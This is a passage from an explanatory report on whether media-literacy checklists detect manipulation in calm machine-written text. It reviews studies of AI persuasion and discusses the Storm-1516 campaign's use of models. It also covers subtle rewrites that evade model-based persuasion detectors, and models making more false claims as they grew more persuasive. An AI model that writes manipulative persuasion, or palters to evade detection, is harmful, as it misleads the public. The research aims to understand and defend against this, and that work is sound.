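# Do the usual checks for manipulation still work on calm, well-written machine text?

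## The checks readers are taught, and how to tell whether a check works

Media literacy is the ability to find, understand and judge what one reads and watches. Schools, libraries, governments and social media companies teach it, and much of what they teach is how to check a text for signs of manipulation, such as bad spelling or an angry tone, that should make a reader stop. Most of these checks date from when people wrote nearly everything. Software can now produce fluent, even-tempered prose in seconds, on any side of any question, so a manipulative text no longer has to have these signs.

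In an invented example, a resident gets a message of about 300 words a week before a local vote on selling the town's water company. It is polite and has no spelling mistakes. It gives the share of water lost to leaks, the age of the pipes, the cost of replacing them, and what happened to bills in four towns that sold. It concedes that opponents have a fair worry about prices, then recommends a yes vote. The resident has never heard of the group that signed it. She can accept the message, doubt it, or spend ten minutes looking into it, but she has plenty of other things to read that day.

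### The standard advice

The most widely distributed checklist is probably Facebook's. In April 2017 the company put ten tips for spotting false news at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries and printed them in full-page newspaper advertisements, as Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) recount in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. The full list appears in Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018). Facebook advises readers to be wary of headlines in capitals with exclamation marks, misspellings and awkward layout, and to check the web address, the dates, the author's sources and whether other outlets carry the story.

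University libraries often teach the older CRAAP test, which librarians at California State University, Chico, devised in 2004. The initials stand for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, and each category has a few questions. Under accuracy, students check whether the tone is unemotional and whether there are spelling or grammar errors.

A current example, from the 2026 US election season, is Onyx Impact's *The Propaganda Playbook* (2026), a guide for communities, journalists and creators. Its "Receipts Check" has three questions to answer before sharing anything. Can you verify the source independently? What is the content meant to make you feel before it gives you facts? Who benefits from the story circulating right now?

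The advice in all three falls under five heads.

| Kind of check | Facebook's tips | CRAAP test | Receipts Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Capitals, exclamation marks, misspellings, awkward layout | Emotional tone, spelling, grammar | Emotion ahead of facts |
| Authorship | Look-alike web addresses, unfamiliar organisations | The author's credentials | The actual post on the actual account |
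| Argument | Unbelievable claims, impossible dates, missing evidence | Support for the claims, age of the information | (none) |
| Outside sources | Other outlets' reports, the author's own sources | Confirmation elsewhere | The primary source in its original context |
| Motive | Satire, deliberate falsehood | Purpose: to inform, sell or persuade | Who gains from the timing |

The water message passes every check in the first row. It even earns some credit on the Receipts Check, because Onyx Impact holds that legitimate coverage gives verified facts first and lets the emotional weight follow. The message uses roughly this order, though its facts may not have been verified.

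The rows also differ in how much effort they take from the reader and the manipulator. The resident can judge wording in seconds without leaving the page, but a manipulator can fix wording just as easily. Looking for other reports takes her several minutes, but to beat that check the manipulator has to change what other people have published or flood the places where she will look. Even in 2018, Facebook did not expect easy signs to be reliable. Antonia Woodford, a product manager there, said of the company's own automatic detection, "There are no clean signals about false news."

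### Manipulation, persuasion and misinformation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what people think or do by communicating with them. It can be honest, as when a doctor's letter urges a flu jab and gives the real figures. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or by hiding its aim. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the reason someone spreads it. Specialists do not fully agree on this last definition. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) cites a survey of 150 misinformation researchers in which 43% defined it as "false and misleading information" and another 30% added that people spread it unintentionally. The broader definition is more useful to readers, who can seldom tell why someone is spreading a claim.

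The three don't always occur together. A neighbour who gets the date of the vote wrong spreads misinformation without trying to persuade anyone. The water message could be manipulative even if every figure were correct, if its writer picked four towns where bills fell and left out nine where they rose. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. Even with a fair selection of towns, the message could be manipulative if the firm that hopes to buy the water company wrote it and invented a residents' group to sign it, because the firm would be hiding its aim.

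Most experiments have people sort true headlines from false ones, which tests whether they can spot misinformation. A check could help them do that and still be of little use against paltering.

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. A user's instructions, called the prompt, can set the tone as easily as the topic. The same model can produce a furious post in favour of selling the water company or a measured letter that concedes one point and relies on figures. A company that builds a chat service on a model can also add standing instructions that the service's users never see. Tone often reveals something about a human writer, such as bad temper, haste or a poor education, but a model's tone mostly reflects its instructions,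 which the resident cannot see.

### What readers actually go by

For *Understanding misinformation* (2024), Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, asked 1,592 adults who had recently come across something they considered false or misleading why they thought so. Respondents could give several reasons, and 46% said they knew the facts of the topic, 43% distrusted its look and feel, 37% had checked it against reputable sources and 34% relied on the poster's record. Italian respondents in *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News* (2025) relied much more on the text itself. Among them, 88% named unusual and superfluous details as a sign of fake news, while 40% named the source's reliability and 36% looked for confirmation elsewhere.

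Both surveys rely on self-reports, and Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* (2025) cautions that many people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check. *People rely on their existing political beliefs to identify election misinformation* (Park, Lee, McGuinness and colleagues, 2026) is a diary study, which gets somewhat closer to behaviour. During the last week of the 2025 federal campaign, 38 Australians sent in political misinformation as they encountered it and gave a reason for each choice. Across 254 examples, the most common reason was that the claim contradicted what the person already knew (28%), followed by perceived bias (22%). Emotional content accounted for 13% and outside verification for only 4%. Part of the gap between that 4% and Ofcom's 37% comes from format, since Ofcom gave people a list of boxes to tick and the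 diary study asked for reasons in their own words, but format probably doesn't explain all of it.

Park and colleagues then gave the examples to a professional fact checker, so the study is one of the few that compare people's reasons with an independent verdict. Of the 156 examples with a verdict, 37% were true and 10% were false. Most of the rest were misleading, unsupported or lacked context. Of the items that participants had flagged for their emotional content, 39% were true, so in this sample emotional content was no better a sign of bad material than the other reasons were. The numbers are small, and a diary of flagged items cannot show how many misleading posts the participants believed.

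People also interpret the same feature in opposite ways. In *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, an interview study with older adults, words in capital letters made one participant suspicious and made another feel sorry for the writer. In an experiment reported in *Are we willing to share what we believe is true?* (2023), people rated soberly worded news as truer than news in a populist style, but their ratings depended more on whether the news was actually true.

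A cue is a feature that a reader takes as a sign of manipulation. Whether she should trust it depends on its validity, which is how much more often it appears in manipulative texts than in honest ones. If 40% of manipulative emails and 10% of honest ones contain a typo, the validity of typos is 30 percentage points. If manipulators switch to a language model and their typo rate falls to 10%, the validity falls to zero. If their rate falls to 2%, a typo becomes weak evidence of honesty, and a reader who still treats typos as a warning will mostly suspect honest writers.

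A check's validity has to be measured, and it can change. Even for human writing, the evidence on typos is mixed. *Linguistic indicators for predicting the veracity of online health rumors* cites one team that found more typos in health rumours and another that found fewer.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model compares the cues that go with the truth with the cues that go with people's judgements. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, used it to test whether people are poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are hardly any good signs to look for. They pooled earlier experiments to find which behaviours lead people to call someone a liar (an impression of incompetence was among the strongest), then compared these with the behaviours that go with actual lying. The two sets largely matched, so people were bad at catching lies mainly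 because the real signs were faint.

That finding is about how people behave when they lie, and it may not apply to written messages. If it does, a longer list of signs will not help the resident much, because the text would contain little evidence of lying.

### How to score a check

Researchers can test a check by giving readers a mix of manipulative and honest texts and asking them to flag the manipulative ones. A flagged manipulative text is a hit, and a flagged honest text is a false alarm. The number of hits can rise because readers have become better at telling the texts apart (improved discernment) or because they flag more of everything (a shift in response bias).

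Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks of this kind, has a measure for each:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52 and 30% becomes about −0.52. A d' of zero means that readers flag honest and manipulative texts at the same rate, and higher values mean better discernment. A c of zero means that readers lean neither way, a negative c that they lean towards flagging texts, and a positive c that they lean towards accepting them.

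Suppose readers take a training course. Beforehand, they flag 70% of the manipulative texts and 30% of the honest ones, which gives a d' of about 1.05 and a c of 0. Afterwards, they flag 80% and 42%, which gives a d' of about 1.04, practically unchanged, and a c of about −0.32. The readers have become more suspicious without getting better at telling manipulative texts from honest ones, yet the organisers might well announce, truthfully, that people now catch more manipulation.

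The number of extra false alarms for each extra catch depends on how common manipulation is. If 10 messages in every 100 are manipulative, a reader who has taken the course catches one more of them (8 instead of 7) but raises about 11 more false alarms (38 instead of 27).

Studies of real readers have found this kind of shift. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience to fake news* (2022) summarises older work on deception, which found that people take messages as true by default. When experimenters made them suspicious of a sender, they got better at spotting false messages and worse at recognising true ones. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* (2024) reports that tips made readers more sceptical of accurate news as well as inaccurate news.

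*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) found that a briefing on common misinformation strategies made people doubt false claims more without making them doubt true ones. However, the gap between their ratings of true and false claims widened by only 0.23 points on a seven-point scale. Trials of prebunking, which teaches people manipulation techniques before they meet them, have had mixed results. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) found that people were no better at telling true headlines from fake ones after playing one well-known prebunking game.

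Whether untrained readers lean towards belief or doubt seems to depend on the task. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rate true news as much more accurate than fact-checked false news, and that they are slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. Tang and Millet (2026), in *Examining the influence of social media cues and platform perceptions*, found the opposite lean among 271 people judging social media posts, who were right about 77% of the real posts and 57% of the fake ones, a c of about +0.28. A change in hits alone is therefore hard to interpret, and trials also need to report how people judged the good texts.

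### A checklist on trial

Guess and colleagues did measure both halves for Facebook's tips. In the US, they surveyed 4,907 people just after the 2018 midterm elections. A randomly chosen group read the ten tips in their original wording. Everyone then rated headlines on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". Each headline looked as it would on Facebook, with its photo and the outlet's web domain. In India, around the 2019 general election, the team tested an adapted set of six tips in surveys of 3,273 people online and 3,744 face to face in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh.

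The table shows the share of headlines that people called somewhat or very accurate. The last two columns apply the formulas above to those rounded shares, counting a headline as flagged if the reader called it inaccurate. Guess and colleagues instead used differences in average ratings.

| Group | False headlines | Mainstream headlines | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, no tips | 32% | 57% | 0.64 | −0.15 |
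| US, tips | 24% | 55% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| India online, no tips | 49% | 63% | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| India online, tips | 44% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.05 |

In the US, the tips made readers more suspicious of headlines in general, but also better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones. By the study's own measure, the gap between ratings of the two kinds grew by 26.5%. In the online sample in India, the gap grew by about 17%, and a larger share of the added doubt fell on mainstream news than in the US. The face-to-face sample in India showed no effect on either kind of headline. Only 11% of that group used WhatsApp, against 90% of the online sample, so judging online headlines was unfamiliar to most of them.

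About three weeks later, the US improvement had shrunk to roughly a third of its original size, and the improvement in India was no longer detectable. The researchers also tracked the web browsing of some US participants and found no measurable change in visits to false news sites.

A general checklist can make people warier of paltering, which misleads without outright falsehood. The US survey included "hyperpartisan" headlines, which were technically factual but deceptively slanted. The tips lowered ratings of these headlines by 0.18 points on the four-point scale, compared with 0.20 for false headlines and 0.05 for mainstream ones. We can't tell from the trial which of the ten tips caused the drop, and because participants could see the outlet's domain, it may have had little to do with wording.

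In the US data, the tips reduced belief most for the headlines that people without tips already found least plausible, and the relationship was strong (a correlation of 0.79). Readers mainly learned to act on doubts they already had. This is less reassuring for the resident with the water message, because a courteous letter full of figures raises few doubts, and nobody in the trial had to judge one.

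## How machine-written persuasion is worded

Machine-written persuasion is often calm, though less reliably than people assume. When researchers simply asked early models to persuade people, the models wrote more calmly than ordinary people did. Later models have written more inflammatory prose than human propagandists, and a real influence campaign used models to publish thousands of gloomy, accusatory articles. In most of these cases, the tone matches the instructions someone gave the model.

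### What early models wrote when asked to persuade

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models from around the time ChatGPT came out. For the first experiment, they asked the model for about 200 words in favour of a total smoking ban in public places, and repeated the request until they had 50 messages. People recruited online wrote another 50 in response to the same request, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive writer. Readers rated their support for the ban from 0 to 100 before and after reading one message, while a control group read something unrelated, such as a history of skiing.

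The second experiment did the same for a ban on assault weapons. The third had no human messages and covered a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration. In the first two experiments, some readers got a machine message that another person had picked as the best of five. The table shows how many more points each group of readers moved than the control group did.

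| Experiment | Machine messages | Lay writers' messages | Machine messages picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban (1,203 people) | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban (2,016 people) | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Four other policies (1,610 people) | 3.15 | (not tested) | (not tested) |

The differences between machine and lay writers could easily be due to chance. Picking the best of five may have helped a little, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

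The machine and human messages differed more in how readers saw their authors than in how much they changed readers' opinions. Readers rated the writer of a machine message as less angry (by 7.25 points) and less given to storytelling (by 9.44 points), but better informed and more logical (by about 3.5 points each). They saw no clear difference in warmth, morality or authenticity. It's unlikely that they were just assuming a computer would be unemotional and logical, since 94.4% of those who read a machine message in the second experiment thought a human had written it, compared with 94.7% of those who read a human message.

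The gap in anger doesn't show up in the emotional vocabulary. Bai and colleagues ran the messages through software that scores a text by the kinds of words in it, and found no significant difference in overall emotional tone. But the human writers used "they" and similar words almost twice as often as the models, and negations such as "not" more than twice as often. They also occasionally wrote "I", which the models almost never did. A message about what *they* will not do for us can sound angry without containing an angry word, and that may be part of what readers noticed.

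"Calm" here only means calmer than text written by members of the public competing for $100. The experiments did not include professional campaigners, who might have sounded just as measured.

The experiments also don't show that a calm tone made the messages persuasive. Readers who saw the author as logical, well informed and not angry tended to be the ones who changed their views, but they gave those ratings after reading. Someone who had just been persuaded to support a smoking ban may have rated the author more highly because they now agreed. To test the effect of tone, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the argument fixed.

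The models are also very old. Bai and colleagues gave the smoking request to GPT-4 in November 2023 and found its wording much like the older model's, but that check is now three years old.

### Heated text on request

Newer models can write highly emotional text. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked them to write propaganda on each subject. They counted rhetorical techniques with a detector they had trained on human propaganda. All three models used more loaded language (words with a strong emotional charge), more exaggeration and more flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling) than human propagandists. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as the humans. Llama and Mistral used less name-calling than the humans.

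The models' propaganda was probably shrill because the researchers asked for it. They told the models to take an extreme position, make bold claims and "adopt a passionate and urgent tone throughout the article". When asked for neutral news articles, all three models used less loaded language, name-calling and exaggeration than human journalists. Llama's propaganda averaged about 24 instances of such techniques per article, while its neutral articles averaged two or three. The two groups of articles covered different sets of subjects, and the detector makes mistakes (it counted sugar prices "languishing" as loaded language), but neither problem is likely to explain a gap that large.

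The experiment did not include instructions to present selective facts in an even tone, which is the case that matters most for the resident with the water message. The propaganda instructions combined selective facts with an urgent tone, while the neutral ones combined a fair account of all sides with an even tone.

Some other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the propaganda request. A request for a courteous letter to residents about a local vote gives a model much less reason to refuse, so safeguards against blatant propaganda may push manipulators towards calmer wording.

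Real propagandists do not always write in a calm, neutral style. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,646 French articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that ran websites posing as news outlets, with 2,385 articles that a mainstream French press group published over the same year. The campaign's articles were vaguer, more opinionated and more negative, and they grew more negative towards the end. On average, 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the mainstream press. One article began with thefts of expensive bicycles and went on to accuse President Macron's government of deepening an economic crisis by ignoring them.

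The operators carelessly left some of their instructions in the published text. On 50 of the 84 websites, Icard and colleagues found fragments of instructions or stray model comments. One article contained a ten-point checklist with the model's notes on how it had carried out each point. The instructions were to rewrite an existing article in French, leave out any mention of other media, condemn Macron and Ukraine's President Zelensky, and speak well of Putin. An order to leave out other media would explain some of the missing quotations, and orders to condemn people would explain some of the negativity.

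The comparison can't show how much of the style came from the machine, because the two collections differ in authorship, purpose and number of outlets, as Icard and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can also study only the campaigns that someone has caught. An operation that leaves its AI instructions in the published text is easier to catch than one that sends polite letters about water bills, so the known campaigns probably make machine propaganda look cruder than it is.

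### Emotional words that nobody asked for

Models also tend to add emotional words when the user says nothing about tone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using a human expert's comments. The models' versions contained 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative words than the first drafts. The students' own revisions of the same essays typically changed each kind of emotional word by less than 5%.

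The models also made the essays more formal, cutting pronouns by 40–60% and raising the score for analytical language. The essays became less personal and their vocabulary more emotional, though nobody had asked for either change.

This seems to conflict with what Bai and colleagues found because the two studies used different measures. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from a list of emotional associations, regardless of context, so a text could contain more of these words without sounding more emotional. A dry sentence about fatal accidents and safety benefits would probably score as both negative and positive, though few readers would call it heated.

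In another part of the study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and about half of them could use a model. Among those who let the model do much of the writing, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people who had no model. This tendency towards neutrality is unlikely to hinder a persuader, since one sentence in the prompt is enough to make the model take a side.

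Wording also varies between models. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka says that ChatGPT's texts about diabetes were more formal than those by Google's Gemini, and tended to use "glucose" where Gemini used "blood sugar". Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy programme MediaWise, complains in the same article of ChatGPT's "broad, sweeping, emotional statements". Both can be right, because a sentence can use formal words and still make a grand claim.

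### Turning the persuasion down

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, come closest to the missing case, in which a text keeps its persuasive content and loses its heat. Their collection, called Persuaficial, holds about 65,000 machine-written texts in six languages. They started from human texts that annotators had marked as persuasive. The English ones came from news articles, posts on X by diplomats and other officials, and arguments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four models then wrote four versions of each:

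- a paraphrase, with the persuasion as strong as before
- a subtle rewrite, with the persuasion "more subtle and harder to detect"
- an intensified rewrite, with a stronger persuasive effect
- an open-ended text, which the model wrote from a neutral one-sentence summary, with the instruction to include persuasion.

Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English texts. They agreed that 88% kept the facts, contained persuasion and followed the instruction, and most of the failures were small factual errors. However, no one measured whether the subtle versions still changed readers' minds, so some may have become harder to detect partly because they had become less persuasive.

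To see how the wording had changed, Modzelewski and colleagues compared 1,500 English originals with their machine versions on 196 features, such as the share of adjectives or the frequency of commas. They measured each change with paired Cohen's d:

d = (average difference) ÷ (standard deviation of the differences)

Each difference is the machine version's value minus its original's, so a positive d means the feature became more common on average. Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for how much the change varied between pairs. For example, if the rewrites average 2 more adjectives per 100 words, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4, d is 0.5. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 69% of the rewrites have more adjectives than their originals and 31% have fewer.

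When GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the subtle versions, it used "might" more often (d = 0.45) and put more of the text into plain statements (0.47) rather than questions, commands or exclamations. It also addressed the reader as "you" less often (−0.45). In the intensified versions, it used more superlatives, such as "best" and "worst" (0.50), and more comparatives (0.49). The open-ended texts had more commands (0.60).

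The biggest changes appeared under every instruction. GPT-4.1 Mini always used a more varied vocabulary than the human writers, with less repetition and a higher share of nouns, verbs and other content words. The absolute values of d for these features ranged from about 0.6 to 1.4. (The share of content words is different from claim density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims.) These features seem to reflect how the model writes in general, and they are of little use for telling whether it is trying to persuade.

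This doesn't make "might" a warning sign. Doctors and scientists also use it when they are being careful, and the study compared persuasive texts only with each other, so it can't show how well the word distinguishes persuasive text from other text.

The evidence suggests that whoever writes the prompt can choose whether the text sounds calm, often in a single sentence. If the prompt doesn't specify a tone, the model's writing tends to be formal and impersonal, with some grand statements.

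### One claim in two wordings

In the earlier example, bills fell in four of the towns that sold their water companies and rose in nine. Someone who wants a yes vote could cite the four towns in either of these invented messages.

> WAKE UP! Every town that sold its water company has seen bills COLLAPSE. The crooks on the council want YOU to keep paying. Vote YES before they bleed your family dry!

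> Some residents understandably worry about prices. In four towns that sold their water companies, average bills fell within three years. That experience might be worth weighing before the vote.

| Cue | Heated message | Calm message |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals and exclamation marks | Present | Gone |
| Insults | "Crooks" | Gone |
| Fear and urgency | "Before they bleed your family dry" | Gone |
| Extreme claim | "Every town", which is false | Gone: "four towns" is true |
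| No sign of another view | Present | Gone: the message grants a worry about prices |
| No source for the bills | Present | Still there |
| Nine towns left out | Present | Still there |

The calm message has plain statements, a "might" and no "you", all features that GPT-4.1 Mini added to its subtle rewrites. Five of the seven cues are gone, and the remaining two are omissions, which are harder to spot than capitals.

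The calm message is also harder to refute. The resident could disprove the heated one by finding a single town where bills went up. If she checks the calm one sentence by sentence, she will find nothing false, because it palters, which means it uses true statements to create a false impression.

### What automated detectors miss

Modzelewski and colleagues also tested whether models could spot the persuasion in these texts. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are persuasive) and recall (the share of persuasive texts that are flagged).

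F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that misses most of the persuasive texts scores low even if it rarely raises a false alarm.

Each English test had 500 persuasive texts and 500 non-persuasive ones. The non-persuasive texts were the same human-written set every time, so a detector's number of false alarms stayed the same, and its F1 could change only with the number of persuasive texts it caught. The table shows GPT-4.1 Mini's results as a detector on the news texts, averaged over the four models that wrote the machine versions. The published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 115 of the 500 non-persuasive texts, or 23%, and the last two columns are calculated from that figure.

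| Persuasive texts in the test | F1 | Share caught | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 0.74 | 72% | 1.33 |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 | 66% | 1.16 |
| Subtle rewrites | 0.40 | 31% | 0.25 |
| Intensified rewrites | 0.81 | 85% | 1.77 |
| Open-ended texts | 0.90 | Almost all | Above 3 |

The detector was close to useless on the subtle rewrites, flagging 31% of them and 23% of texts with no persuasion. But it caught nearly every open-ended text, so models seem to be heavy-handed when they write persuasion freely. The same pattern appeared in all six languages.

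The size of the drop depended on the detector. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell only from 0.76 to 0.65 on the same news texts. By the same arithmetic, it caught about 71% of the subtle rewrites but also flagged 46% of the non-persuasive texts. Its d' was 0.64, so it was better than GPT-4.1 Mini at telling subtle rewrites from non-persuasive texts.

These detectors were models, so the results may not apply to people. The researchers had told them to be "very conservative" and to answer no when unsure, which would make them catch less manipulation, particularly in subtle texts. The detectors also judged short passages by their wording alone, whereas the resident can ask who sent the message or look up the four towns.

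Asking GPT-4.1 Mini for subtle rewrites made the persuasion harder to detect, but software could more easily recognize the text as machine-written. Using the same 196 features, simple classifiers could tell the subtle rewrites from human persuasive texts with 84–87% accuracy, compared with 74–76% for the model's paraphrases.

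## How far machine-written persuasion moves people, and why

In recent experiments, a chat with a leading language model shifted people's opinions by roughly 8 to 14 points on a 0–100 scale, and a single machine-written message shifted them by 6 or 7. Much of the shift faded within months. The models that made the most factual claims generally moved people most, and people showed almost no sign of noticing when those claims were false.

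### One message or a whole conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The total of 76,977 participants counts some of the 42,357 individuals more than once. The experiments covered 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a 0–100 scale, and most then chatted with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion, in points, between the people exposed to persuasion and the control group.

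The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Some participants instead read a static message of about 200 words, written by a model. The water message is also static, so the resident can't get answers to her objections, as she could in a dialogue with a model. She can also stop reading whenever she likes.

A static message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a dialogue with the same model moved people 2.9 points further. GPT-4.5, a larger model, moved readers by 6.9 points with a static message and people by a further 3.6 in dialogue. The paper reports dialogue's advantage as 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, though dividing 2.9 by 6.1 gives about 48% for GPT-4o.

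The dialogue's advantage over the static message didn't last. When the researchers went back to people from the GPT-4o comparison a month later, the dialogue still had an effect of 3.2 points and the static message 3.0. The estimate for the static message is rough (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5), but there is no sign that dialogue has a larger lasting effect.

These static messages were more persuasive than the ones Bai and colleagues tested in 2022, which moved Americans by 2 to 4 points. Newer models may explain part of the difference. The issues may too, because many Americans have already made up their minds about assault weapons.

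### Facts worked better than stories

The model received one of eight prompts, chosen at random for each dialogue. The basic prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt called for plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. Others called for storytelling, moral reframing (tying the position to the listener's own values) or deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing).

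The information prompt produced an average effect of 10.60 points, against 8.34 for the basic prompt. The next best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that these techniques may suit people better than machines. A personal story is probably less persuasive when the teller has had no personal experiences.

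Tailoring the argument to the individual added 0.43 points, even though some models had the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. Model size mattered more, with persuasion rising about 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in the computing power used in initial training. But two versions of GPT-4o that were similar in size and differed in their later training were more than 3 points apart.

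What the most persuasive set-ups shared was high claim density (many fact-checkable claims). Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the prompts, the relationship was roughly:

average opinion = a + 0.30 × average number of claims

Here *a* is a constant for each round of chats. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, so ten more would be associated with about 3 more points.

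To get this slope, the researchers averaged all the conversations under each prompt, which gave eight points for each round of chats, and fitted a line through them. They didn't add claims one by one to the same conversation. Since the prompts were assigned at random, the differences between the averages do come from the prompts. But a prompt that asks for facts also changes the order of the argument, the length of the replies and how closely the model responds to what the person says. The slope combines all of these, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding a claim. It also comes only from dialogues, so if the water message contains eight claims, we can't multiply by 0.30 and conclude that they would move readers 2.4 points.

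But other comparisons point the same way. In one experiment, open models generated at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points. The chosen replies also contained more claims, although the models had not been asked for more.

### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted any claim scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% of all claims met that threshold.

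The share of accurate claims was lower where the models were most persuasive. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under the other prompts and 62% under the information prompt. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 82% to 72% in one experiment and from 70% to 56% in another. At GPT-4o's rates, a chat with 25 claims under the information prompt would contain nine or ten inaccurate ones, while a chat with ten claims under the other prompts would contain about two.

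The information prompt asked for *high-quality* evidence, so the models were not instructed to deceive. They seem to have run short of solid facts and kept making claims anyway. Someone who sincerely supports selling the water company could ask a model for a well-evidenced letter and unknowingly send out several false claims.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Once the researchers took the total number of claims into account, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and this didn't make it more persuasive. But this test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

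Scoring claims one at a time also misses paltering, so a chat that scores 100% for accuracy can still mislead.

### Models against champion debaters

The 2025 experiments compared models with each other, while *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three experiments on political opinions, all the models used the information prompt.

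The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and could see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
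|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, while the other rows pool all three experiments on political opinions. The improvement from coaching was small enough that it could be due to chance.

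The models had an advantage in speed and length. A debater typically took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. So Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested models that had to write messages of human length and wait as long as a human would before sending them. Under these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

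People who talked to the restricted models also thought their partner's arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. Both ratings fell by about 12 points, while ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much. This suggests that the restriction mainly reduced the information people received, but it made the messages both shorter and slower, and the experiment can't separate those effects. Only the length matters for a letter, because the resident reads it at her own speed.

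Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, meaning that each doubling of the claims went with the same gain in persuasion. Counting only the accurate claims lowered the share to 75%.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies they ended up making four or five. The restricted models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims was evidently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or fitted them more closely to what the other person had just said.

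The models in the study used fewer intensifiers than the human persuaders, both absolute ones (such as "completely") and milder ones (such as "very"), and fewer hedges (such as "perhaps"). Accounting for these differences didn't reduce the models' lead. Someone who judged the two sides by how much they exaggerated would have been more suspicious of the humans, who were less persuasive.

### Why more claims might persuade more

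Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues give three possible explanations and say that their data can't separate them.

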